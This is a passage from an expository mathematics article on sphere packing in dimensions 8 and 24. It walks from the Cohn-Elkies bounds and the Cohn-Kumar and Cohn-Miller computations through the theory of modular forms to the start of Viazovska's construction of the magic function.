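With m = 11, the bound in dimension 8 was too high by a factor of 1.000001, compared with 1.01216 for the best earlier bound. In dimension 24, the factor fell from 1.27241 to 1.0007071. The roots had also moved close to the vector lengths of the lattice. In dimension 8, three successive double roots had 2π|x|² equal to 37.705, 50.285 and 62.893, while the lengths √6, √8 and √10 give 37.699, 50.265 and 62.832.

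These bounds are rigorous even though a computer search produced them. Cohn and Elkies chose rational values of 2π|x|² for the roots, which made all the coefficients rational. They then used Sturm's theorem, an exact method for counting the real roots of a polynomial, to confirm they had missed no sign changes. They could not prove that the search would approach the best possible bound as m grew.

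### The Leech lattice among lattices

Cohn and Kumar took the search much further in dimension 24, using a polynomial of degree 803 whose coefficients are fractions with denominator 10³⁰⁰⁰. They report that their computers took about a month to find it, but that checking the finished proof takes only an hour. The polynomial gives r ≤ 2(1 + 6.851 × 10⁻³²), so no packing in dimension 24 is denser than the Leech lattice by more than a factor of 1 + 1.65 × 10⁻³⁰. In dimension 8, where they needed less precision, the corresponding factor was 1 + 10⁻¹⁴.

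Cohn and Kumar needed such precision in *Optimality and uniqueness of the Leech lattice among lattices* to prove that the Leech lattice is the unique densest lattice in its dimension. They start with any lattice Λ of covolume 1 that is at least as dense as the Leech lattice, so its nonzero vectors have length at least 2. By Poisson summation, the sum of f over Λ is at least f̂(0) = 1. The origin contributes exactly 1, and the only other positive terms come from vectors with lengths between 2 and r. A bound for spherical codes allows at most 196,560 such vectors, which together contribute less than 1.65 × 10⁻³⁰. The negative terms must also total less than this in absolute value, so f is almost zero at every nonzero vector of Λ. The lengths of these vectors are therefore all extremely close to 2, √6 or √8, or else at least about √10.

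A second auxiliary function shows that Λ has more than 196,559 vectors of length close to 2, so it has exactly 196,560. The angles between them nearly match those in the Leech lattice, and Cohn and Kumar proved that only one arrangement has this pattern of angles, so Λ is at most a slight deformation of the Leech lattice. Mathematicians already knew that any slight deformation into a different lattice lowers the density. Λ is therefore the Leech lattice. The same method gave a new proof that E8 is the unique densest lattice in dimension 8.

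### Why a tiny gap is not a proof

An upper bound that exceeds the known density by a factor of 1 + 1.65 × 10⁻³⁰ does not rule out a slightly denser packing. For a whole-number quantity, such as the number of balls that can touch another ball, an upper bound less than 1 above the known value proves that value is the maximum, but a density need not be a whole number.

The argument for lattices closes the gap using facts that are unavailable for general packings. Cohn and Kumar pointed out that nobody knew whether E8 or the Leech lattice was even locally optimal once the balls could move away from a lattice arrangement. Every ball in a lattice packing also has the same number of neighbours, whereas their method controls only the average in a general packing, so a few balls might have far fewer neighbours than the rest. Cohn and Kumar thought overcoming this would take a major advance and finding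 the exact function was the right approach.

More computing power could not close the gap either, because a magic function has infinitely many roots and a nonzero polynomial has only finitely many. Every function built from a polynomial in this way therefore gives a bound slightly above the density of the lattice. An infinite sequence of such functions would be enough, but only with a proof that its bounds converge to that density. Cohn raises the possibility that the bound agrees with the density for a hundred decimal places and then diverges from it. A guess based on a pattern can also fail. The value of r² is 2 in dimension 8 and 4 in dimension 24, but the computed value in dimension 16 is 3.02525931… rather than 3.

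### Fixing the roots in advance

Cohn and Miller (2016), in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing*, skipped the search by specifying the root locations in advance. For each k, they used a polynomial of degree 4k − 1, which has 4k coefficients, and imposed 4k conditions: f(0) = 1 and the roots that a magic function and its transform must have at the first k lattice lengths. They proved that exactly one polynomial satisfies these conditions.

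With the exact lattice lengths, the bound in dimension 8 fell to 1.00000097 times the density of E8 at k = 40, but then it rose again. At k = 130 the calculation gave 0.916 times the density. A valid bound cannot be lower than the density of E8, so this result showed that the function had developed unwanted sign changes. Cohn and Miller compare this with Runge's phenomenon, in which a polynomial forced through many points oscillates wildly between them.

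They fixed the problem by leaving roughly the first two thirds of the roots in place and moving the rest outwards by increasing amounts, up to 25% in the squared length of the last one. The bounds then improved steadily. This table shows by what fraction they exceeded the density of the lattice:

| k | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 100 | 6.1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
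| 200 | 8.0 × 10⁻³⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 600 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵¹ |

These figures are not strictly theorems, because Cohn and Miller did not check them in exact arithmetic. They conjectured that the functions converge as k grows and that the limits have no unwanted real roots. Proving both conjectures would have solved the packing problem in dimensions 8 and 24.

### Rational coefficients

With so many reliable digits, Cohn and Miller could study the limiting functions themselves. They scaled them so that f(0) = f̂(0) = 1 and expanded them in powers of r. Only even powers occur, and the coefficients of r² appeared to be rational:

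| | Computed coefficient of r² | Conjectured value |
|---|---|---|
| f, dimension 8 | −2.7000000000… | −27/10 |
| f̂, dimension 8 | −1.5000000000… | −3/2 |
| f, dimension 24 | −2.6276556776556… | −14347/5460 |
| f̂, dimension 24 | −1.3141025641025… | −205/156 |

One other exact value has a simple explanation. Poisson summation for a stretched copy of f gives

Σ f(sx) = s⁻ⁿ Σ f̂(y/s),

with both sums over the lattice. Differentiating at s = 1 removes almost every term, because f and f̂ have double roots at nearly all the lattice lengths. What remains is N r f′(r) = −n f̂(0), where r is the shortest length and N is the number of vectors that have it. So f′(√2) = −1/(30√2) in dimension 8, and f′(2) = −1/16380 in dimension 24. No comparable argument explained the coefficients of r².

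Further patterns appeared. In dimension 8, the integral of f(r) r³ from 0 to infinity seemed to be exactly 1/15. Cohn and Miller also kept the roots at the E8 lengths while changing the dimension n in the Fourier transform, and conjectured that for 0 < n < 10

f(0)/f̂(0) = −(n⁴ − 56n³ + 1184n² − 11200n + 40320) / (16(n − 10)(n − 14)(n − 18)).

At n = 8 this equals 1, as Poisson summation over E8 requires.

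These fractions were evidence of an exact formula, because a function that just happened to solve an optimisation problem would have no obvious reason to produce them. Miller told de Laat and Vallentin that he and Cohn had recognised the fractions using a website that suggests closed forms for decimals. The fractions were related to Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of rational numbers prominent in the theory of modular forms, and Miller took this as a strong hint that modular forms were involved.

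The coefficients of r⁴, such as 4.2167501240… for f in dimension 8, matched no simple expression, so researchers could not define the magic functions directly from a pattern in their power series. Explicit formulas later explained the four rational values and, as Cohn (2025) notes in *Sphere packing and the magic dimensions 8 and 24*, confirmed them all.

### Controlling a function and its transform together

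It is easy to write down a function with double roots at every √(2k). In dimension 8, one example is

f(r) = sin²(πr²/2) e^(−πr²).

Writing the sine in terms of complex exponentials turns f into a sum of Gaussians, and transforming each of them gives

f̂(r) = ½ e^(−πr²) + ⅛ e^(−πr²/2) cos(πr²/2).

This transform is nonzero at every required point. It is negative at √2, positive at 2, negative at √6, and so on, so it also changes sign infinitely often. Cohn attributes the difficulty of controlling a function and its transform at the same time to the uncertainty principle, by which controlling the function precisely means losing control of the transform.

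Splitting f into f₊ and f₋ gives two separate problems, because each part must vanish wherever f and f̂ both do. Each part must still be an eigenfunction with infinitely many prescribed roots. Cohn and Miller could write the polynomial approximations to each part as determinants whose size grew with k, but they found no way to make sense of the infinite determinant in the limit.

They made more progress on an easier problem that requires single roots. In dimension 24, for example, sin(πr²/2) e^(−√3πr²/2) vanishes at every √(2k) and has eigenvalue −1. They found similar formulas in other dimensions divisible by 4, but for only one of the two eigenvalues in each dimension. They could not even guess a formula for the other.

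Cohn and Elkies had already tried several constructions in their original paper. Replacing the sine in the one-dimensional magic function with a Bessel function gives a valid f in every dimension, but in dimension 8 its bound is about 0.291, roughly 15% above the density of E8. They found this function with the calculus of variations, looking for an f that no small change could improve. Their derivation did not allow f̂ to have roots inside its support, and a magic function needs such roots. They could set up a version that allowed these roots, but could not solve it.

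Modular forms were an obvious candidate because of their close ties to lattices, and many people suggested them. Cohn told de Laat and Vallentin that he had once tried the Laplace transform of a modular form, which builds a radial function by adding up Gaussians with weights taken from the form. He saw no way to give the function the right roots and dropped the idea.

Elkies recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Sphere Packing Solved in Higher Dimensions* (2016) that he and Cohn had given many talks and convened a conference or two in the hope that someone in another field would recognise the function, but nobody did. Thomas Hales thought that finding it would take a Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician famous for producing deep formulas seemingly from nowhere. Cohn writes that he first worried that someone else would find an easy solution and make him feel foolish, and later feared that he would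 die without knowing the answer.

Viazovska had just written her doctoral dissertation on modular forms when Andrii Bondarenko suggested, around 2013, that they work on dimension 8 together. They worked on it on and off with Danylo Radchenko until the two men moved on to other problems and Viazovska continued alone. She told de Laat and Vallentin that she had tested the function she built from a modular form by computing approximations from linear equations much like those of Cohn and Miller, and checking that they converged to it.

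## Modular forms used in the proofs

Viazovska's proof uses only the basic theory of modular forms. A modular form is a function of a complex variable with two symmetries, which are so restrictive that a few coefficients of a power series determine the whole function. One of these symmetries matches how the Fourier transform acts on a Gaussian.

### Two maps on the upper half-plane

The upper half-plane is the set of complex numbers z = x + iy with y > 0. Two maps send it to itself:

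T: z → z + 1 and S: z → −1/z.

T is a sideways shift. S exchanges the inside and the outside of the unit circle, and its result stays in the upper half-plane because the imaginary part of −1/z is y/|z|². Combining T and S in all possible ways gives the modular group, which consists of the maps

z → (az + b)/(cz + d), with integers a, b, c, d and ad − bc = 1.

For example, S takes (2 + i)/5 to −2 + i, and applying T twice takes −2 + i to i. The same procedure moves any point into the region where |x| ≤ ½ and |z| ≥ 1. A power of T shifts the point so that |x| ≤ ½. If the point then lies inside the unit circle, applying S raises its imaginary part, and the two steps are repeated until the point is in the region.

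A modular form of weight k is a function f on the upper half-plane that has a complex derivative everywhere, stays bounded as y grows, and satisfies

f(z + 1) = f(z) and f(−1/z) = zᵏ f(z).

These two rules imply that f((az + b)/(cz + d)) = (cz + d)ᵏ f(z) for the other maps in the group. Applying S twice returns z to itself and multiplies f by (−1/z)ᵏ zᵏ = (−1)ᵏ, so a form of odd weight would equal its own negative and therefore be zero, which leaves only even weights of interest.

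Since f has period 1, it has a Fourier series in the variable q = e^(2πiz),

f = a₀ + a₁q + a₂q² + …,

which is its q-expansion. The absolute value of q is e^(−2πy), so q tends to 0 as z moves up the half-plane, and the boundedness condition rules out negative powers of q. On the imaginary axis, where z = it, q is the real number e^(−2πt), which lies between 0 and 1.

### E4, E6 and Δ

The simplest way to make a modular form is to add up (mz + n)⁻ᵏ over all pairs of integers (m, n) except (0, 0). Replacing z by z + 1 turns mz + n into mz + (m + n), which belongs to another pair. Replacing z by −1/z turns it into (nz − m)/z, which also belongs to another pair apart from the factor 1/z. Both maps therefore only reorder the terms, and S brings out the factor zᵏ. Reordering is safe when the sum converges absolutely, which it does for k > 2. Scaling the sum to make its constant term 1 gives the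 Eisenstein series of weight k. The proofs use those of weights 4 and 6:

E4 = 1 + 240q + 2160q² + 6720q³ + …

E6 = 1 − 504q − 16632q² − 122976q³ − …

The coefficient of qⁿ in E4 is 240σ₃(n), where σ₃(n) is the sum of the cubes of the divisors of n. In E6 it is −504σ₅(n), with fifth powers instead of cubes. The similar notation is confusing, because E4 and E6 are functions but E8 is a lattice.

Multiplying modular forms adds their weights, so E4³ and E6² both have weight 12. They begin 1 + 720q and 1 − 1008q, and their difference begins 1728q. Dividing by 1728 gives the discriminant

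Δ = (E4³ − E6²)/1728 = q − 24q² + 252q³ − 1472q⁴ + ….

It also has a product formula,

Δ = q (1 − q)²⁴ (1 − q²)²⁴ (1 − q³)²⁴ ….

No factor is zero, because 0 < |q| < 1, and the factors approach 1 so quickly that the product is not zero either. Hariharan (2025) adds in *Viazovska’s Magic Function in Dimension 8* that Δ(it) is positive for every t > 0, which follows from the same formula because every factor is then a positive real number.

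Because Δ has no zeros, dividing by it creates no poles anywhere in the upper half-plane. The quotient f/Δ satisfies the same two rules as f with the weight lowered by 12. The only side effect is at infinity, where

1/Δ = q⁻¹ + 24 + 324q + …

grows like e^(2πy). If f has no constant term, its own factor of q cancels this growth and f/Δ is again a modular form.

### Why a few coefficients fix a form

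Modular forms of a given weight k form a finite-dimensional space. Zagier proves this in *Elliptic Modular Forms and Their Applications* by counting the zeros of a form that is not identically zero. He counts zeros in the region |x| ≤ ½, |z| ≥ 1, treating points that the group can exchange as one point. A zero at i counts as one half, and a zero at the corner e^(2πi/3) counts as one third, because some maps in the group fix these points. The sum of these counts and the order of the zero at infinity, which is the exponent of the first nonzero term in the q-expansion, is always k/12.

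The proof integrates f′/f around the boundary of the region to count the zeros inside. The integrals along the two vertical sides cancel because T maps one side to the other. S maps the left half of the bottom arc to the right half, so their integrals cancel except for a remainder proportional to k, which comes from the factor zᵏ. The top edge contributes the order at infinity.

It follows that no nonzero form has negative weight, since the total cannot be negative. None has weight 2 either, because the total would be 1/6, which is not a sum of nonnegative multiples of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The total for Δ is 1, and its zero at infinity accounts for all of it, which proves again that Δ has no zeros in the upper half-plane.

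Two forms of weight k are equal if their coefficients agree through qᵐ, where m is k/12 rounded down, because their difference then has a zero at infinity of order greater than k/12 and must be zero. The constant term therefore determines a form in weights 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the first two coefficients determine a form in weight 12.

E4² and the Eisenstein series of weight 8 both have weight 8 and constant term 1, so they are equal, because the space of modular forms of weight 8 is one-dimensional. For example, the coefficient of q² in E4² is 2 × 2160 + 240² = 61,920. In the Eisenstein series, it is 480 times the sum of the seventh powers of the divisors of 2, or 480 × 129 = 61,920. The coefficients of qⁿ agree for every n, although Zagier remarks that such identities are not easy to prove by direct arithmetic.

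Division by Δ also provides a way to write any form f of weight at least 4 in terms of E4 and E6. Subtract a multiple of some product E4ᵃE6ᵇ of the same weight to remove the constant term, divide by Δ, and repeat with the quotient, whose weight is 12 lower. Every modular form is therefore a polynomial in E4 and E6. The forms of weight 12, for example, are the combinations of E4³ and E6². (Proving the dimension formula in Lean, a program that checks proofs, took a non-standard argument because its library lacked contour integration, according to *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026).)

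### Counting the vectors of E8 and the Leech lattice

The theta series of an even unimodular lattice Λ is

Θ(z) = Σ e^(πi|x|²z) over x in Λ = N₀ + N₁q + N₂q² + …,

where Nₙ is the number of vectors with squared length 2n. Only whole powers of q occur because every squared length is even, and this gives the rule for T. For S, set z = it. Then Θ(it) is the sum of the Gaussian e^(−πt|x|²) over the lattice, and Poisson summation in dimension d gives

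Θ(it) = t^(−d/2) Θ(i/t).

When d is 8 or 24, t^(d/2) equals (it)^(d/2), so this equation is the same as Θ(−1/z) = z^(d/2) Θ(z) on the imaginary axis. Two complex-differentiable functions that agree on a line agree everywhere, so Θ is a modular form of weight d/2.

The theta series Θ of the E8 lattice has weight 4, and its constant term is 1 because only the zero vector has length 0. The constant term determines a modular form of weight 4, so Θ = E4. The lattice therefore has 240σ₃(n) vectors of squared length 2n for each n ≥ 1, which gives 240 vectors for n = 1 and 2160 for n = 2. Since σ₃(n) is never zero, every length √(2n) occurs.

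In dimension 16, the weight is 8 and the only possibility is again E4², so the two even unimodular lattices in that dimension must have the same number of vectors of every length.

The theta series of the Leech lattice has weight 12, so two coefficients determine it. The first is 1, and the second is 0 because the lattice has no vectors of squared length 2. Since E4³ = 1 + 720q + 179280q² + …, the only form with these coefficients is

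Θ = E4³ − 720Δ = 1 + 0q + 196560q² + 16773120q³ + ….

The coefficient of q² is 179,280 + 720 × 24 = 196,560, which agrees with the direct count of the shortest vectors. That count required the Golay code, while this one needs only the dimension and the missing length √2. Slipper also writes the series as (7E4³ + 5E6²)/12 and as the Eisenstein series of weight 12 minus (65520/691)Δ. With τ(n) for the coefficient of qⁿ in Δ, the second form gives the number of vectors of squared length 2n as

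(65520/691) × (σ₁₁(n) − τ(n)).

This must be a whole number, so 691 divides σ₁₁(n) − τ(n) for every n. Ramanujan discovered this congruence without using lattices.

Theta series also explain why even unimodular lattices exist only in dimensions divisible by 8. In any dimension d, Poisson summation gives Θ(−1/z) = (z/i)^(d/2) Θ(z) for such a lattice. Radchenko (2020), in *Modular forms and their applications III*, applies S followed by T three times, which brings every point back to where it started. From z = i the path is

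i → 1 + i → (1 + i)/2 → i.

The three steps multiply Θ by 1, (1 − i)^(d/2) and ((1 − i)/2)^(d/2), whose product is e^(−πid/4). Since Θ(i) is a sum of positive numbers, it is not zero, so the product must be 1. This happens only when 8 divides d.

### E2 and quasimodular forms

Continuing the pattern of the Eisenstein series down to weight 2 gives

E2 = 1 − 24q − 72q² − 96q³ − …,

where the coefficient of qⁿ is −24 times the sum of the divisors of n. The series converges throughout the upper half-plane, but E2 cannot be a modular form because none has weight 2. The argument for E4 and E6 fails because the double sum no longer converges absolutely, so reordering its terms can change its value. The change is small and explicit:

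z⁻² E2(−1/z) = E2(z) − 6i/(πz).

The product formula for Δ leads quickly to this rule. Let D = q d/dq = (1/(2πi)) d/dz. Applying D to the logarithm of the product and expanding each factor gives DΔ/Δ = E2. When we take the logarithm of both sides of Δ(−1/z) = z¹²Δ(z) and differentiate, the factor z¹² contributes 12/z, which becomes −6i/(πz) after division by 2πi. Zagier instead proves the rule for E2 first and deduces from it that the product is a modular form.

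We can test the rule at z = i, which S fixes. There the rule becomes −E2(i) = E2(i) − 6/π, so E2(i) should be 3/π = 0.95493…. The first three terms of the series, with q = e^(−2π), give 1 − 0.04482 − 0.00025 = 0.95493.

A quasimodular form is a polynomial in E2, E4 and E6 in which every term has the same weight. Its depth is the highest power of E2 that appears, so ordinary modular forms have depth 0 and E2 itself has depth 1. *Inequalities involving polynomials and quasimodular forms* (2026) starts from an equivalent definition by the transformation rule: for a form F of weight w and depth s, z⁻ʷF(−1/z) is a polynomial of degree s in 1/z whose coefficients are functions of z with period 1. Squaring the rule for E2 gives an example with weight 4 and depth 2:

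z⁻⁴ E2(−1/z)² = E2(z)² − (12i/π) E2(z)/z − 36/(π²z²).

The eigenfunctions with eigenvalue +1 in dimensions 8 and 24 both come from forms of depth 2.

Quasimodular forms also arise from differentiation. The derivative of a modular form is generally not modular, because differentiating the factor zᵏ leaves an extra term, but it is always quasimodular. Ramanujan found the formulas

- DE2 = (E2² − E4)/12,
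- DE4 = (E2E4 − E6)/3,
- DE6 = (E2E6 − E4²)/2.

Each derivative raises the weight by 2 and the depth by at most 1, but subtracting a multiple of E2 can prevent the increase in depth. For a modular form F of weight k, the Serre derivative DF − (k/12)E2F is again a modular form, of weight k + 2. *Algebraic proof of modular form inequalities for optimal sphere packings* (2024) quotes Kaneko and Koike's generalisation that if F has weight w and depth s, the same expression with k = w − s has depth at most s.

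### Weakly holomorphic forms

A weakly holomorphic form satisfies the same rules as a modular form, but its q-expansion may have finitely many negative powers of q. The best-known example has weight 0:

j = E4³/Δ = q⁻¹ + 744 + 196884q + ….

Weakly holomorphic modular forms can have negative weight, as 1/Δ does. Those of a given weight form an infinite-dimensional space, because they allow division by any power of Δ.

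The search for a particular weakly holomorphic form remains finite if we limit the negative powers of q it may contain. If the form has no power below q⁻ᵐ, multiplying it by Δᵐ gives an ordinary modular form whose weight is 12m higher. That form belongs to a finite-dimensional space, so we can find its coefficients by solving linear equations. The same method works for quasimodular forms.

### The group Γ(2) and three theta functions

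Requiring symmetry under fewer maps allows more functions. The group Γ(2) consists of the maps (az + b)/(cz + d) in the modular group with a and d odd and b and c even. It contains the shift z → z + 2 but neither T nor S. A modular form for Γ(2) need only satisfy the weight-k rule for these maps. It has period 2 instead of 1, so its expansion can contain half-integer powers of q.

The modular group divides into six shifted copies of Γ(2), so applying S and T to a form for Γ(2) produces at most six different functions. The growth condition requires each of them to stay bounded as y grows.

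The forms that the proofs need come from three theta functions, each a sum over all integers n:

θ00(z) = Σ e^(πin²z) = 1 + 2q^(1/2) + 2q² + …

θ01(z) = Σ (−1)ⁿ e^(πin²z) = 1 − 2q^(1/2) + 2q² − …

θ10(z) = Σ e^(πi(n+½)²z) = 2q^(1/8) + 2q^(9/8) + ….

Each has weight ½, which brings in awkward square roots of z. Their fourth powers avoid this problem and are modular forms of weight 2 for Γ(2). T and S only exchange them, up to sign:

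| F(z) | F(z + 1) | z⁻² F(−1/z) |
|---|---|---|
| θ00⁴ | θ01⁴ | −θ00⁴ |
| θ01⁴ | θ00⁴ | −θ10⁴ |
| θ10⁴ | −θ10⁴ | −θ01⁴ |

The rules for T follow from the series, and those for S follow from Poisson summation over the integers. The three functions also satisfy the Jacobi identity

θ01⁴ + θ10⁴ = θ00⁴.

Forms of weight 2 for Γ(2) make up a two-dimensional space, so checking two coefficients proves the identity. Both sides begin 1 + 8q^(1/2), with the left side's terms coming from (1 − 8q^(1/2)) + 16q^(1/2). Cohn notes that θ00⁴ and θ01⁴ generate all the modular forms for Γ(2). Those of weight 2k are the linear combinations of k + 1 products of these two functions, so finding one with given properties is again linear algebra.

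The theta functions are also related to the forms for the full modular group. Zagier gives the identities

θ00⁸ + θ01⁸ + θ10⁸ = 2E4 and θ00⁸ θ01⁸ θ10⁸ = 256Δ.

The first identity restates the construction of the E8 lattice. The eighth power of θ00 counts the points of eight-dimensional space with integer coordinates, and averaging it with θ01⁸ keeps only those whose coordinate sum is even. Half of θ10⁸ counts the points with half-integer coordinates and an even sum. The coefficients of q in these two parts are 112 and 128, the numbers of shortest vectors of each kind. The second identity shows that none of the three theta functions has a zero in the upper half-plane.

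For the full modular group, the rule for S determines how a form behaves near 0 from how it behaves at infinity. Forms for Γ(2) have more freedom. On the imaginary axis θ01⁴(it) tends to 1 as t grows, but the table gives

θ01⁴(it) = t⁻² θ10⁴(i/t) ≈ 16t⁻² e^(−π/t)

for small t, which tends to 0 faster than any power of t.

### The Fourier transform of a complex Gaussian

The real Gaussians e^(−πt|x|²) belong to a larger family, e^(πi|x|²z), in which z = it gives the real ones. The absolute value of such a function is e^(−πy|x|²), so it decays exactly when y > 0, that is, when z is in the upper half-plane. In dimension d,

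e^(πi|x|²z) has the transform (i/z)^(d/2) e^(πi|y|²(−1/z)),

where y on the right is the frequency vector. For z = it this is the rule for real Gaussians. Both sides have complex derivatives in z, so the rule extends from the imaginary axis to the whole upper half-plane. The factor in front is z⁻⁴ in dimension 8 and z⁻¹² in dimension 24.

Apart from that factor, taking the Fourier transform of a Gaussian amounts to applying S to z. Applying T replaces z by z + 1 and multiplies the Gaussian by e^(πi|x|²), which equals 1 exactly when |x|² is an even integer. The required roots of the magic functions all lie at such squared lengths.

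To build a Fourier eigenfunction from Gaussians, we can try adding them up with weights given by a function φ. In dimension 8, let

f(x) = ∫ φ(z) e^(πi|x|²z) dz, with z running up the imaginary axis from 0 to infinity.

If the integral converges well enough, we can transform each Gaussian separately and then substitute w = −1/z. The factor z⁻⁴ becomes w⁴, dz becomes w⁻² dw, and the path now runs from infinity down to 0. Reversing it gives

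f̂(y) = −∫ φ(−1/w) w² e^(πi|y|²w) dw.

If φ satisfies the rule for S with weight −2, then φ(−1/w)w² = φ(w) and f̂ = −f. In dimension d, the same calculation requires weight 2 − d/2, which is −10 in dimension 24. Slipper calls this the first strong sign that modular forms might help with the magic functions.

A nonzero form φ of negative weight for the full modular group does not yet give a construction, because the integral diverges for every x. Such a form must contain negative powers of q, so φ(it) grows exponentially as t increases. The Gaussian decays faster than this when |x| is large, but the rule for S makes φ(it) similarly large near t = 0, where the Gaussian is close to 1. The forms for Γ(2) and the quasimodular forms give two ways to avoid this divergence, because their behaviour near 0 can differ from their behaviour at infinity.

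## The function with eigenvalue +1 in dimension 8, March 2016

On 14 March 2016, Viazovska posted a proof that no packing of equal balls in eight dimensions is denser than E8. The proof depends on an explicit formula for g, the magic function whose existence Cohn and Elkies had conjectured in 2003. The formula combines two Fourier eigenfunctions: a, which equals its own transform, and b, whose transform is −b. Viazovska builds both from modular forms by nearly the same method, but a also requires E2, a series that is not quite modular.

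She was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Humboldt University of Berlin, according to de Laat and Vallentin. Her earlier partners on the problem, Andrii Bondarenko and Danylo Radchenko, were old colleagues from Kyiv. Quanta Magazine's *In Times of Scarcity, War and Peace, a Ukrainian Finds the Magic* (2022) recounts that she wrote her first research paper with Bondarenko, and that in 2011 the three submitted a paper on spherical designs to the *Annals of Mathematics*. A spherical design is a finite set of points on a sphere such that any polynomial up to a given degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. In their paper, the three settled a question from the 1970s about how many points such a set needs as the degree grows.

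Viazovska later told Quanta Magazine that the sphere packing problem felt as if it belonged to her. According to EPFL's *Maryna Viazovska, explorer of mathematical dimensions*, the work took two years and the finished proof was 23 pages long. In the paper, she thanks Bondarenko for sharing his ideas and Radchenko for ideas and help with numerical computations. On the evening the paper appeared, the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh emailed Henry Cohn a link with the subject line "Wow!". Cohn recalls that the construction looked like nothing anyone had tried.

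### Forcing the roots with a sine factor

Both eigenfunctions need a simple root at √2 and double roots at 2, √6, √8 and so on. Adding up Gaussians with weights from a modular form produces eigenfunctions, but it offers no obvious control over their roots. Viazovska's solution, in the words of Cohn, was to insert the roots "by brute force". She looked for functions of the form

sin²(πr²/2) × ∫ G(t) e^(−πr²t) dt, with t from 0 to infinity.

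The integral is the Laplace transform of G, evaluated at πr². The squared sine supplies a double root at every √(2k).

However, the sine factor has more roots than it should. It has a double root at √2, where a simple one is needed. Near the origin it behaves like π²r⁴/4, a root of order four, although g(0) must equal 1. The integral must therefore have poles at √2 and 0 to cancel the excess. Such poles come from the growth of G(t) for large t, and elementary integrals show what each kind of growth contributes:

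| Term in G(t) | Its Laplace transform | Result after multiplying by sin²(πr²/2) |
|---|---|---|
| e^(2πt) | 1/(π(r² − 2)) | simple root at √2 |
| t | 1/(π²r⁴) | nonzero value at 0 |
| 1 | 1/(πr²) | double root at 0 |
| t e^(2πt) | 1/(π²(r² − 2)²) | no root at √2 |
| t² | 2/(π³r⁶) | pole at 0 |
| t² e^(2πt) | 2/(π³(r² − 2)³) | pole at √2 |
| e^(4πt) | 1/(π(r² − 4)) | only a simple root at 2 |

Only the first three terms are acceptable. For a, the function G must contain e^(2πt) and t, may contain a constant, and all its other terms must decay.

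This leaves the harder problem of making the product an eigenfunction. The Fourier transform turns one Laplace transform into another, but this calculation no longer works when the sine factor is included.

### An easier case with single roots

Cohn explains the way out through a simpler problem that has no known use in sphere packing. We want a radial function h in dimension 8 with ĥ = −h and with single roots at √n for every whole number n from 3 onwards. Let

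h(r) = ½ ∫ χ(z) e^(πir²z) dz,

where z runs along the upper half of the unit circle from −1 to 1, and χ has period 2 and tends to zero quickly at both ends of the path.

The roots of h come from the periodicity of χ. If we expand χ in powers of e^(πiz) and set r = √n, integrating over one full period removes every term except the one in e^(−πinz), and h(√n) is the coefficient of that term. If χ has only finitely many negative powers of e^(πiz), h vanishes at all but finitely many of the points √n.

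The semicircle takes care of the Fourier transform, because the map z → −1/z sends it to itself with its direction reversed. The same substitution as for a path up the imaginary axis then gives ĥ = −h if χ(−1/z)z² = χ(z). Cohn finds a suitable function,

χ = q⁻¹ + 8q^(−1/2) − 240 − 6176q^(1/2) − …,

which gives h(√2) = 1, h(1) = 8 and h(0) = −240. Poisson summation confirms these values. Since ĥ = −h, the sum of h over any lattice that is its own dual must be zero. Over the integer points the sum is −240 + 16 × 8 + 112 × 1 = 0, and over E8 it is −240 + 240 × 1 = 0.

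For r > √2 we can cut the semicircle at its top and straighten the two halves into vertical lines, one rising from −1 and the other coming down to 1. The integrals along these lines differ only by a factor depending on r, and together they give

h(r) = sin(πr²) × ∫ χ(1 + it) e^(−πr²t) dt, with t from 0 to infinity.

A sine times a Laplace transform is thus another way to write an integral along a path that z → −1/z preserves. It is not clear how to adapt the semicircle to produce double roots, but in the sine form we can square the sine and then look for the path.

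### Bending the contours

Let F be a function on the upper half-plane without poles, still to be found, and set

a(r) = −4 sin²(πr²/2) × ∫ F(z) e^(πir²z) dz, with z from 0 to i∞.

The factor −4 makes the sine easy to expand, since

−4 sin²(πr²/2) = e^(iπr²) − 2 + e^(−iπr²).

Multiplying the Gaussian e^(πir²z) by e^(iπr²) gives e^(πir²(z+1)), which is equivalent to shifting the path of integration one unit to the right. Multiplying by e^(−iπr²) shifts it one unit to the left. So a is the sum of three integrals of the Gaussian along vertical lines, with weight F(z + 1) on the line above −1, −2F(z) on the line above 0, and F(z − 1) on the line above 1.

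These lines are awkward for the Fourier transform. Slipper points out that z → −1/z preserves the line above 0 but sends the line above 1 to a semicircle from −1 to 0, which is not among the original paths. We therefore first replace the lines above −1 and 1 with paths that follow the unit circle from −1 and 1, respectively, to i and then go straight up the imaginary axis. Since F has no poles, Cauchy's theorem allows this change as long as the integrand tends to zero high in the half-plane, which it does when r is large enough.

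All three paths now share the part of the imaginary axis above i, where we can add their weights:

| Path | Weight on the Gaussian |
|---|---|
| −1 to i | F(z + 1) |
| 1 to i | F(z − 1) |
| 0 to i | −2F(z) |
| i to i∞ | F(z + 1) − 2F(z) + F(z − 1) |

The map z → −1/z fixes i, exchanges −1 with 1, and exchanges 0 with i∞, so it permutes these four paths. In dimension 8, transforming the Gaussian and then substituting −1/z for z turns a weight H(z) into H(−1/z)z² on the new path. The simplest way to obtain â = a is to require each transformed piece to equal the piece already on its new path. That gives two conditions:

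F(1 − 1/z) z² = F(z − 1),

F(z + 1) − 2F(z) + F(z − 1) = 2F(−1/z) z².

The first condition comes from matching the two arcs, and the second from matching the two parts of the imaginary axis, with a change of sign because the map reverses their direction. Matching the pieces the other way round gives the same conditions with −1/z in place of z.

Both become simpler in terms of φ(z) = F(−1/z)z², or equivalently F(z) = φ(−1/z)z². The first condition then reads

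φ(−1 − 1/(z − 1)) = φ(−1/(z − 1)),

so φ has period 1. The left side of the second is the second difference of F, the discrete counterpart of a second derivative. The second difference of φ(−1/z)z² must therefore equal 2φ(z).

### Why modular forms are not enough

A weakly holomorphic modular form of weight 0 meets both conditions. It has period 1, and φ(−1/z) = φ(z), so F(z) = z²φ(z). The second difference of z² is

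(z + 1)² − 2z² + (z − 1)² = 2,

and φ comes out as a common factor because shifting z by 1 does not change it. The result is 2φ(z), as required.

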